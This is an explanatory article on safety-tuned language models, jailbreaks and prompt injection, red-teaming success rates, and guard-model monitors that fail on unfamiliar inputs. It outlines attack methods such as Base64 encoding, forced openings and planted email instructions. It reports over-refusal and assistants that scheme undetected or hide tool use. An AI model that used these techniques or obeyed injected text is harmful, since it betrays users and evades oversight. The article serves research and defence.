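# Unusual prompts, safety-tuned language models and the coverage of red-teaming

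## Safety tuning, attack prompts and red-teaming

A large language model is a program that replies to a piece of text, called the prompt, by continuing it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and to ignore instructions that strangers plant in web pages and emails. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail, in order to measure or fix the failures. How much this search reveals depends on how far a model's good behaviour on familiar attack prompts carries over to unfamiliar ones.

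### From pretraining to refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model assigns a high probability to each token in an enormous body of text, given the tokens before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists public web pages, public and private datasets and the output of other models as sources of this text. Text on that scale covers many languages, dialects, codes and genres. A pretrained model can work in most of them, but it has no settled tendency to refuse anything.

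Safety tuning comes afterwards and uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies demonstrations, each a prompt x with a good reply y, and adjusts the weights to lower −log p(y | x), which makes the good reply more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a reward r(x, y), and training raises the probability of replies that score well. When the scorer is a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers human raters prefer, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic engages crowd workers for these preference judgments and for adversarial testing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, describes demonstrations as teaching a prior over desirable behaviour, and reinforcement learning as rewarding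 safe behaviour on malicious prompts. Both methods optimize an average over only the prompts that somebody collected or generated, so behaviour on other prompts depends on how the training generalizes.

Refusal is the simplest behaviour to train, but it is often not the best response. Developers also train models to complete a request safely, which means helping with the harmless part and leaving out the rest. Someone who asks which household cleaners react badly together can learn to store them apart without learning how to produce a gas. Models can also over-refuse, which means turning away a harmless request because it touches a sensitive subject. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so developers report over-refusals as well as harmful replies. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable replies to single-message harmful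 requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### Ranking instructions by their source

A model trained to decline harmful requests also needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. A typical application gives it a system message from the application's developer, messages from the user, and the output of tools such as web search. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models of the time often gave all of this text the same priority. It proposed ranking the system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs. OpenAI's more recent descriptions add a separate developer level between system and user.

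The ranking matters only where instructions conflict. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the instruction is aligned and the model should comply. Telling it to become a gardening helper instead would be a misaligned instruction. Wallace and colleagues generated training data for both cases. For aligned instructions, they had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, then split each request and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. The model was trained to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it was trained to respond as if the lower-ranked text were absent, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data using both demonstrations and human feedback.

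Wallace and colleagues also deliberately kept some attacks out of training: all jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system message, and instructions planted in the output of any tool except the web browser. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on these held-out attacks, so the training also helped against attacks it did not include. However, the model became worse at answering harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which suggests that it had partly learned what attacks look like. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years later, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published recipe that trained more than three or four levels, and proposed one with five.

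### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safety tuning was meant to withhold. As a harmless example, if a developer trained a model never to write limericks, a user who got one by asking for five lines of comic verse rhymed AABBA would have jailbroken it.

A prompt injection makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. In a direct injection, the user gives those instructions. For example, a developer builds an application that lists the verbs in whatever the user types. The user types a sentence telling it to say hello, and it says hello instead of listing the verbs in that sentence. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the model reads on the user's behalf. A user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a line telling summarizers to include the word "marmalade".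 The summary includes the word, and the user, who did nothing wrong, may never learn why.

Researchers differ on whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, class jailbreaks as a type of direct injection because the user supplies the hostile text in both. OpenAI's researchers treat the two separately. This distinction is useful in practice because a jailbreak asks for content that the model should never produce, whereas most injected instructions, such as a request to forward an email, would be acceptable from the right person. In the scenario that Shi and colleagues test, a user asks Gemini to summarize recent emails, one of which comes from an attacker and tells the model to send the user's private information elsewhere. They point out that a model with flawless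 judgment about harmful content could still follow that instruction.

### Testers, access and judges

People did the first red-teaming, and still do much of it. Shi and colleagues found their first working injections against Gemini by hand, but then found that manual work could not keep up with the randomness of the model's replies and the pace of new versions. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the prompts. The program is often an attacker model that generates a prompt, receives the defender model's response and uses it to generate another.

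An attacker's level of access determines how much it can learn from a failed attempt. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's reply. Gray-box access adds the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, or estimates of them, so the attacker can tell how close an attempt came to succeeding. White-box access includes the model's weights, which anyone can get once a developer publishes them, and lets the attacker calculate which changes to a prompt would most raise the chance of a chosen reply. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually have black-box access. A developer testing its own model can give testers more access, so an in-house success rate is a poor guide to what an outsider would achieve.

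A person or a program must then decide whether the attack worked. For injections, a simple rule can be enough. Shi and colleagues checked whether Gemini had called the attacker's chosen function with the private data in it. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because the reply is free text and may comply in part. The crudest rule counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied it to attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three small open-weight models. The rule gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies merely translated the request back into English, and the rule counted these as successes.

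Language models are better judges than phrase lists, but how much better is disputed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them against 6,642 human labels on a five-step scale (outright refusal, evasion, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance), counting the last three as harmful. The judges did little better than chance. But in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, from the same family as one of those four, agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. The samples probably explain much of the gap. Human labellers in the larger study saw only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the near-chance result applies to hard cases. In both studies, the judges' errors made the attacks look more successful than they were.

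Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic for such errors. If an attack truly succeeds with probability α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would report about 5.9% for an attack that works 1% of the time. When successes are rare, most of the reported ones can be mistakes.

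### Attack success rate

The term "attack success rate" has two meanings. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number made. The rate within k attempts is the share of requests or scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1% and k = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 1% per attempt and about 63% within 100 attempts.

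Real attempts do not follow this formula. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions.

| Attempts | Formula, p = 1% | Formula, p = 4.7% | Measured, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
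| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate keeps rising but falls well behind, as it would if some requests were harder than others. If a model complies with ten out of 100 requests on 10% of attempts and never complies with the other ninety, the average chance per attempt is 1%, as before. But after 100 attempts at each request, the success rate is only about 10%, because the model has complied with nearly all of the ten and none of the rest. A failed attempt is evidence that the request is a hard one, so it lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that for any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many prompts, that chance can shrink much more slowly, as a power law,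 if enough of them have success chances close to zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the averaged curve is a clean power law, but it also derives the curve from differences in difficulty between prompts.

Other dependencies raise the rate. An attacker that reads each refusal and revises its prompt makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues found in *GPT-Red* that revising prompts in sequence worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repetition had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

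A success rate therefore means little without its k. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score counted a request as broken if the best of 392 responses passed, while the lower score was based on a single response per request. Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer even without an attack, because whether a model refuses can vary from one try to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, it complied with none of them on a single try. After 100 tries each, with the wording unchanged, their language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%.

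The success of an attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

An attack success rate also depends on the attacks used to measure it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct injections in August 2026, but those injections came from GPT-Red, the attacker model OpenAI had used in training it. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a stored set of attacks failed after small changes to the attack. In the limerick example, a tester could ask for a limerick in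 a thousand familiar ways, be refused every time and report a success rate of zero, yet a request for five lines of comic verse would still work. The model can understand the new wording, but its training to refuse does not cover it, which researchers call mismatched generalization.

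## What makes a prompt unusual for a model

A request for five lines of comic verse is ordinary English, and pretraining data contain many similar requests. It is unusual only compared with the examples used to train the model to refuse limericks. Anyone who calls a prompt unusual therefore has to say which data they are comparing it with.

### Distribution shift

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. Let P be the distribution that the training examples came from, and Q the distribution of the inputs the model receives in use. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines distribution shift as any difference between the two, P ≠ Q. It adds that no model can generalize to a Q that bears no resemblance to P, so researchers have to state which kinds of shift they mean.

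Let L(x) be 1 if the model fails on prompt x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in use is the average of L under Q. If P gives some probability to every prompt that Q does, this equals a weighted average under P:

E_Q[L(x)] = E_P[(Q(x) / P(x)) × L(x)].

Training minimizes the unweighted average loss under P. A prompt that is rare under P hardly affects that average, so a model can fail on it and still look well trained. When people start to send that prompt, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) becomes large and the failure raises the average loss under Q. Where P(x) is zero, the training examples give no direct information about the prompt, so the model's response depends entirely on how it generalizes.

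Most shift is natural, meaning that nobody intends the model to fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of medical images from another hospital's machines and speech in an unfamiliar accent. Natural shift also occurs when a chatbot gains users who write in other languages or bring new tasks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replacing written passages with automatic transcripts of speech. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave exactly the right answer to 60.0% of questions about the written passages, but to only 49.5% of questions about the transcripts.

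An adversary chooses Q after studying the model, so a low failure rate on ordinary traffic does not limit the failure rate under attack. Suppose a model fails on one in a million prompts drawn from P. A natural shift that makes those prompts a hundred times as common raises the failure rate to only 0.01%. But an attacker who finds one of them can choose a Q that contains only that prompt, and the model then fails every time.

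Li and colleagues also distinguish covariate shift, in which the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, from semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a category absent from the training data. Rewording a harmful request is a covariate shift, since refusal is still correct. A new kind of harm is closer to a semantic shift, because no training example shows the right response.

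### Common in pretraining, rare in safety tuning

A language model has more than one training distribution, and the text used for safety tuning is far smaller and narrower than the text used for pretraining. A prompt can therefore be common in pretraining data but rare in safety-tuning data. In that case the model can answer the prompt, but its training included few or no examples that connect it with refusal. The table shows the four combinations of common and rare across the two datasets.

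| | Common in safety-tuning data | Rare in safety-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in pretraining data** | A plain harmful question of a well-known kind | A fluent question of a kind that nobody collected |
| **Rare in pretraining data** | A published gibberish attack that developers have since trained on | A new string of gibberish |

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) draw a similar map, with safety-tuning data as a small region inside pretraining text, which lies inside the space of all meaningful text. They note that some safety-tuning data may fall outside the pretraining region, as in the lower left cell of the table. They call their test questions "in-distribution", meaning typical of pretraining text, but the same questions may well be unusual relative to the safety-tuning data.

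The upper right cell matters most for jailbreaks and prompt injections. It is also the hardest for outside researchers to study, because developers rarely publish their safety-tuning data. Researchers have to measure how unusual a prompt is against some other body of text, and each common measure uses a different one.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

The oldest measure is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

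exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)).

Text with higher perplexity is less predictable to the model. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it catches strings that no person would write. But a pretrained model's probabilities reflect its pretraining text, so they cannot show that a fluent question was missing from safety tuning. Averaging also hides short unusual passages. If 490 tokens of a conversation have a log probability of −2 each and ten have −12, perplexity rises only from 7.4 to 9.0, even if those ten tokens are the attack. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared text probability with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Probability was better at detecting shifts in background features, such as domain or style, and worse at detecting shifts in meaning. Li and colleagues point out that generative models sometimes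 assign higher probability to data from outside their training distribution than to data from inside it.

Embedding distance works on meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. For two texts, researchers often use one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. To compare one text with a whole dataset, they can use the Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding e and a dataset with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

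(e − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ,

which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the dataset varies little.

This distance depends on which distinctions the embedding records. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In larger models, only some directions in the embedding helped to detect images from outside the training classes. Keeping just those directions raised the scores by more than ten points on average, but the useful directions differed from one set of such images to the next, so choosing them required examples of the images to be detected. These were image classifiers. A language model's embeddings record far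 more distinctions, but these may not include the one that separates a new attack from a familiar request.

Suresh and colleagues looked further inside the model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. If x is the list of activations, z the strengths of the features and D the dictionary, training minimizes

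‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Familiar inputs should need few features, while unfamiliar ones should need more, be reconstructed poorly, or both.

To test this where they knew the training data exactly, Suresh and colleagues trained a small model of 25 million parameters on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes. A typo in every word raised the number of active features in one middle layer by nearly 30%. They also combined the two signs of unfamiliarity into one score:

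F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on training data and pᵢ the share of training examples in which feature i is active. A feature active in half of the examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% gets a weight of about 4.6. The score averaged 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare, which matches the order a reader would expect.

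The table gives their results for distinguishing stories with typos from clean ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about its predictions, so it serves as a proxy for text probability.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

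With typos in 20% of words, the sparse-autoencoder score had almost no correlation with entropy or Mahalanobis distance (below 0.09 in absolute value). With typos in 80% of words, the correlations rose to 0.43 with entropy and 0.66 with Mahalanobis distance. The measures agree more about plainly strange text than about mildly unusual text. Many attacks probably fall in the mild range, where how unusual a prompt is depends on the measure used.

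The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Suresh and colleagues sent 9,938 published jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% worked. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Some difference was bound to appear, because the researchers had picked those features for that correlation. Two other results are more informative. Successful prompts also activated more features in total, and a classifier that used only the count of extra features sorted about two thirds of the prompts correctly, where guessing would get half. These results compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so they do not show how either differs from an everyday request. The autoencoder for Llama had learned its features from a million ordinary chatbot conversations, so the count reflects distance from everyday chat and provides little direct evidence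 about Llama's safety-tuning data.

Suresh and colleagues then trained Llama so that successful jailbreaks produced the same features as failed ones. On 1,988 prompts not used in this training, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with no rise in refusals of harmless requests. Those prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

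### Three hard cases

Fluent, natural questions are the hardest case for any measure based on oddity. Addepalli and colleagues began with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each one, they had an unaligned model write answers and then had GPT-4o write questions that would lead to those answers, about 1,000 in all. They did not ask for questions that would get past a refusal or revise the questions in response to the target model's replies. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write about the same number of simple paraphrases. When GPT-4o was the target, it refused all 100 original requests on a single try. But for 89 of them, at least one natural question drew a reply that the judge marked as unsafe, compared with 67 for the paraphrases. With a threshold of at least ten unsafe replies, the figures were 68 and 38.

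A filter based on text probability could not have flagged these questions. Addepalli and colleagues scored each prompt by its least probable stretch of five words, which avoids the averaging problem. The mean log probability was −48 for the original requests and −55 for the natural questions, compared with −145 and −368 for prompts from two attacks that add meaningless strings. Embedding distance was somewhat informative. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate fell as the questions came closer to the original request, though it was still near 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

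Judging errors could explain a good part of the unsafe replies counted for GPT-4o, which averaged only 36 per 1,000 questions. In a labelled sample, the judge had wrongly marked about one in ten safe replies as unsafe, although plain refusals are easy to judge, which would keep the number of errors down. Some of the successful questions would also suit a class on computer security, so answering them is not clearly a failure. Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that a prompt can be close to ordinary text and still fall outside what safety tuning covers.

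Gibberish, by contrast, is rare in every kind of training data, but a string of random characters gets no harmful answer by itself because the model can't interpret it. Unusual text can also make models less capable. In the tests by Suresh and colleagues, typos in three quarters of the words lowered Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 53.7% to 46.3%. To use gibberish as an attack, someone has to search for a string that makes the model comply when it is added to a readable request. Such strings are unusual for both pretraining and safety tuning, which makes them easy to filter. When Addepalli and colleagues removed every word not found in a dictionary, the success rate of one such attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 11%, while the rate for the natural questions fell only from 95% to 88%.

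Whether a prompt is unusual also depends on the model, and can change with the model's next version. An attack stops being unusual once developers add examples of it to safety tuning. Addepalli and colleagues saw signs of this in the original requests. Mistral 7B, an older model, complied with 35 of the 100 on a single try, while GPT-4o and two other recent models complied with none, possibly because their developers had trained on the benchmark. The results for paraphrases fit that explanation. On Mistral 7B, an average of 357 in 1,000 paraphrases worked, more than three times as many as the natural questions. On GPT-4o, the natural questions worked more often, at 36 in 1,000 against 22 for paraphrases. Once a model has learned to refuse a request, slight rewording helps less, and an attacker has to move further from the original.

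### Is the label circular?

The label "out of distribution" cannot explain these cases if researchers apply it whenever an attack succeeds and withhold it whenever one fails. Some definitions have this fault. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier survey that described out-of-distribution data as "test samples to which the model cannot generalize." Under that definition, saying that a model failed because a prompt was out of distribution means only that it failed.

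The plain definition, P ≠ Q, avoids this but is too broad, since almost any two real collections of prompts differ in some way. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize it for letting people believe their progress is general when it holds only for limited kinds of shift. They distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic) and ask researchers to state which shift they tested.

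Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter definition, which does not refer to failure. Q is out of distribution relative to P if nearly all of Q's probability lies in regions that hold almost none of P's. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) likewise defines the familiar domain by the training data alone, so a model's errors do not affect which inputs count as outside it. Either definition would answer the objection if researchers could apply it, but for a commercial model they usually cannot, because they do not know P. They see an attack succeed and infer that the training data lacked it, so in practice the reasoning becomes circular again.

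A researcher can decide which kinds of example to leave out of the training data, train a model on the rest, and then test it on the missing kinds. Those kinds count as unusual because they were left out, whether the model fails on them or handles them well.

### Fixing the training data in advance

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They tested guard models, which are separate classifiers that read a conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. Their results therefore show how well guard models recognize unsafe conversations, and might not apply to a chatbot's own refusals.

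They trained the guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure. In four of the seven test sets, the prompts themselves differ from the training data:

- jailbreaks
- conversations in which the assistant misrepresents tools that are missing or have failed
- conversations in which it uses tools without telling the user
- requests for code that it answers with insecure code

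The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies, in which the assistant schemes to harm the user while avoiding detection, flatters the user extravagantly, or gives advice meant to gain control over the user. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the training data for each excluded property. It found matches in under 4% of conversations for most properties and in 7.8% for controlling advice. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model.

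Many of these failures appear in pretraining text, but Feng and colleagues argue that this does not make them familiar in the relevant sense, because a model learns mainly after pretraining which behaviour counts as harmful.

Each guard model's alarm threshold was set so that the model wrongly flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The table shows how many unsafe conversations one guard model, built on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B, then caught alone and with two detectors of unfamiliar input added.

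| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The guard model did worse on every excluded kind of input than on familiar ones, but it still caught most of the controlling advice, and it missed about 9% of the familiar cases. If inputs were called unfamiliar only because the model failed on them, it could not have caught any unfamiliar ones or missed any familiar ones. MOOD therefore answers the charge of circularity.

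Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because spotting a security hole in working code may be harder than spotting an abusive reply. Training a guard model on some insecure code and testing it on other insecure code would show how much of the difficulty comes from the task, but Feng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

They tried four kinds of detector. One trains five guard models and takes the highest of their scores, in the hope that they will disagree about unfamiliar input. Another measures perplexity, using a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations so that the reference is the guard model's own data. A third measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe training conversations. The last asks an instruction-following model how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable. To combine a detector with the guard model,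 they added the two scores,

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_detector(x),

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They used none of the unfamiliar test data in setting it.

Feng and colleagues report that the best combination raised the average catch rate from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar set. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The next table gives each method's average over those seven sets and its false alarms on 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training set.

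| Method | Unfamiliar failures caught | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and stated certainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model and both distance and perplexity | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The five guard models made much the same mistakes, so combining them did not help. Perplexity helped with flattery, where many words in the reply are unexpected, but not with the tool conversations, where averaging hides the few revealing tokens. Mahalanobis distance helped most where the activations lay far from the line that separates safe from unsafe training conversations. Several test sets lay close to that line, probably because training had never required the guard model to represent what made them different,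 much as training had never required the image classifier to separate cats from dogs.

The gains also varied with the underlying model. A guard model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.9% with both detectors, slightly above the 28.5% that a 32-billion-parameter version scored without either. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model raised the average by less than half a point. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings were poor for a model of that size.

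The false alarms are a serious problem because a monitor that flags nearly every safe conversation in Swahili would be useless to people who speak it, and new users and languages arrive all the time. Feng and colleagues found that adding only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it caught as many unsafe conversations as before. But someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. The added data may also make the detector miss harmful conversations in Swahili, so that only the guard model could catch them. The benchmark can't test this because it contains no harmful Swahili conversations.

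## Why refusal does not extend to unusual prompts

A chatbot has to recognize that a request is harmful and then decline it, and either step can fail when the prompt is unlike the examples the chatbot was trained on. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation. It proposes two causes, mismatched generalization and competing objectives, and tests them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Those models are several generations old, so their failure rates are out of date, but researchers still use the two causes to explain new attacks.

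### The argument from mismatched generalization

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety-tuning data cover only a small part of what a model understands.
2. The refusal that a model learns depends on features of those data, such as their language, format and style, and not only on the harm in a request.
3. The model's ability to understand and carry out requests extends to many inputs that lack those features.
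4. Therefore, there are harmful requests that the model understands but does not refuse.

The conclusion leaves open how many such requests there are and how hard they are to find.

Outsiders cannot check how much the safety-tuning data cover, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Still, safety-tuning data are so much narrower than pretraining data that the premise about coverage is hard to doubt. The size of the gap is unknown, and the gap may be shrinking now that developers use attacker models to produce training examples.

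The ability to comply is easier to test. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming, and encoded them in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They labelled each reply by hand as complying, refusing or unclear, for example because the model had not understood. The table gives the percentage of replies in each category.

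| Model | Plain request | Encoded request | Encoded request and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 / 97 / 0 | 0 / 53 / 47 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 38 / 56 / 6 |
| GPT-4 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 9 / 88 / 3 | 34 / 66 / 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo decoded Base64 too poorly for the attack to work, and it also failed on a harmless request encoded the same way. GPT-4 could decode it, so its greater ability made it vulnerable to the attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because safety tuning has to cover each new kind of input that a model learns to read. They also argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a request written in it.

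The middle column, where only the request was encoded, supports the argument less. GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude v1.3 97%, although their safety tuning probably included few or no encoded requests. Refusal therefore extended well beyond familiar text. It failed far more often when the reply had to be encoded too, so a large part of the weakness came from writing encoded text rather than reading it. Each of the 32 requests counts for about three percentage points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

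The most important premise is that refusal depends on features of the training data. If safety tuning taught a model to refuse whatever causes serious harm, in any form, thin data would not matter. Claude v1.3 gives some evidence for the premise. It refused every harmful request in the role-play attacks, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so it had partly learned to react to the role-play. The model that Wallace and colleagues trained on the instruction hierarchy also refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks. But behaviour alone can't show which rule a model has learned, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis about poorly understood failures.

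### Competing objectives

Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues speak of competing objectives when a prompt sets these aims against each other. The conflict is built into the usual formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which looks for the model p that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × D_KL(p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x)).

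Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and p₀ is the model before this stage of training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over replies drawn from p, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. If p₀ would have answered a harmful request, the penalty pulls p back towards answering it.

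Wei and colleagues tested this cause with pairs of similar prompts that differed in how hard they made it to refuse. When they told GPT-4 to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, it gave harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. It gave harmful answers to 25% of requests under rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and to none when those rules were reversed. The prompts in each pair were about equally unusual, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference.

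The two causes make different predictions:

| | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts that should fail** | Those that make refusal costly, even in familiar wording | Those unlike the safety-tuning data, even if they put no pressure on the model |
| **Effect of greater ability** | Failures persist, because the aims still conflict | New failures appear as the model learns to read new kinds of input |
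| **Effect of more varied safety data** | Small, unless it changes which aim wins | Failures disappear for the kinds of input added |

There is some evidence for each. The natural questions that Addepalli and colleagues generated put no pressure on the model, so competing objectives can hardly explain why they worked. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests. This is what we would expect from mismatched generalization when training covers only one kind of attack.

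Many attacks probably involve both causes. An instruction to open a reply in a certain way, for example, puts pressure on the model and may also be rare in its safety data. The most effective single method in the study combined several simple ones and worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist several methods individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from the model's training data.

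### Safety tuning in the first few tokens

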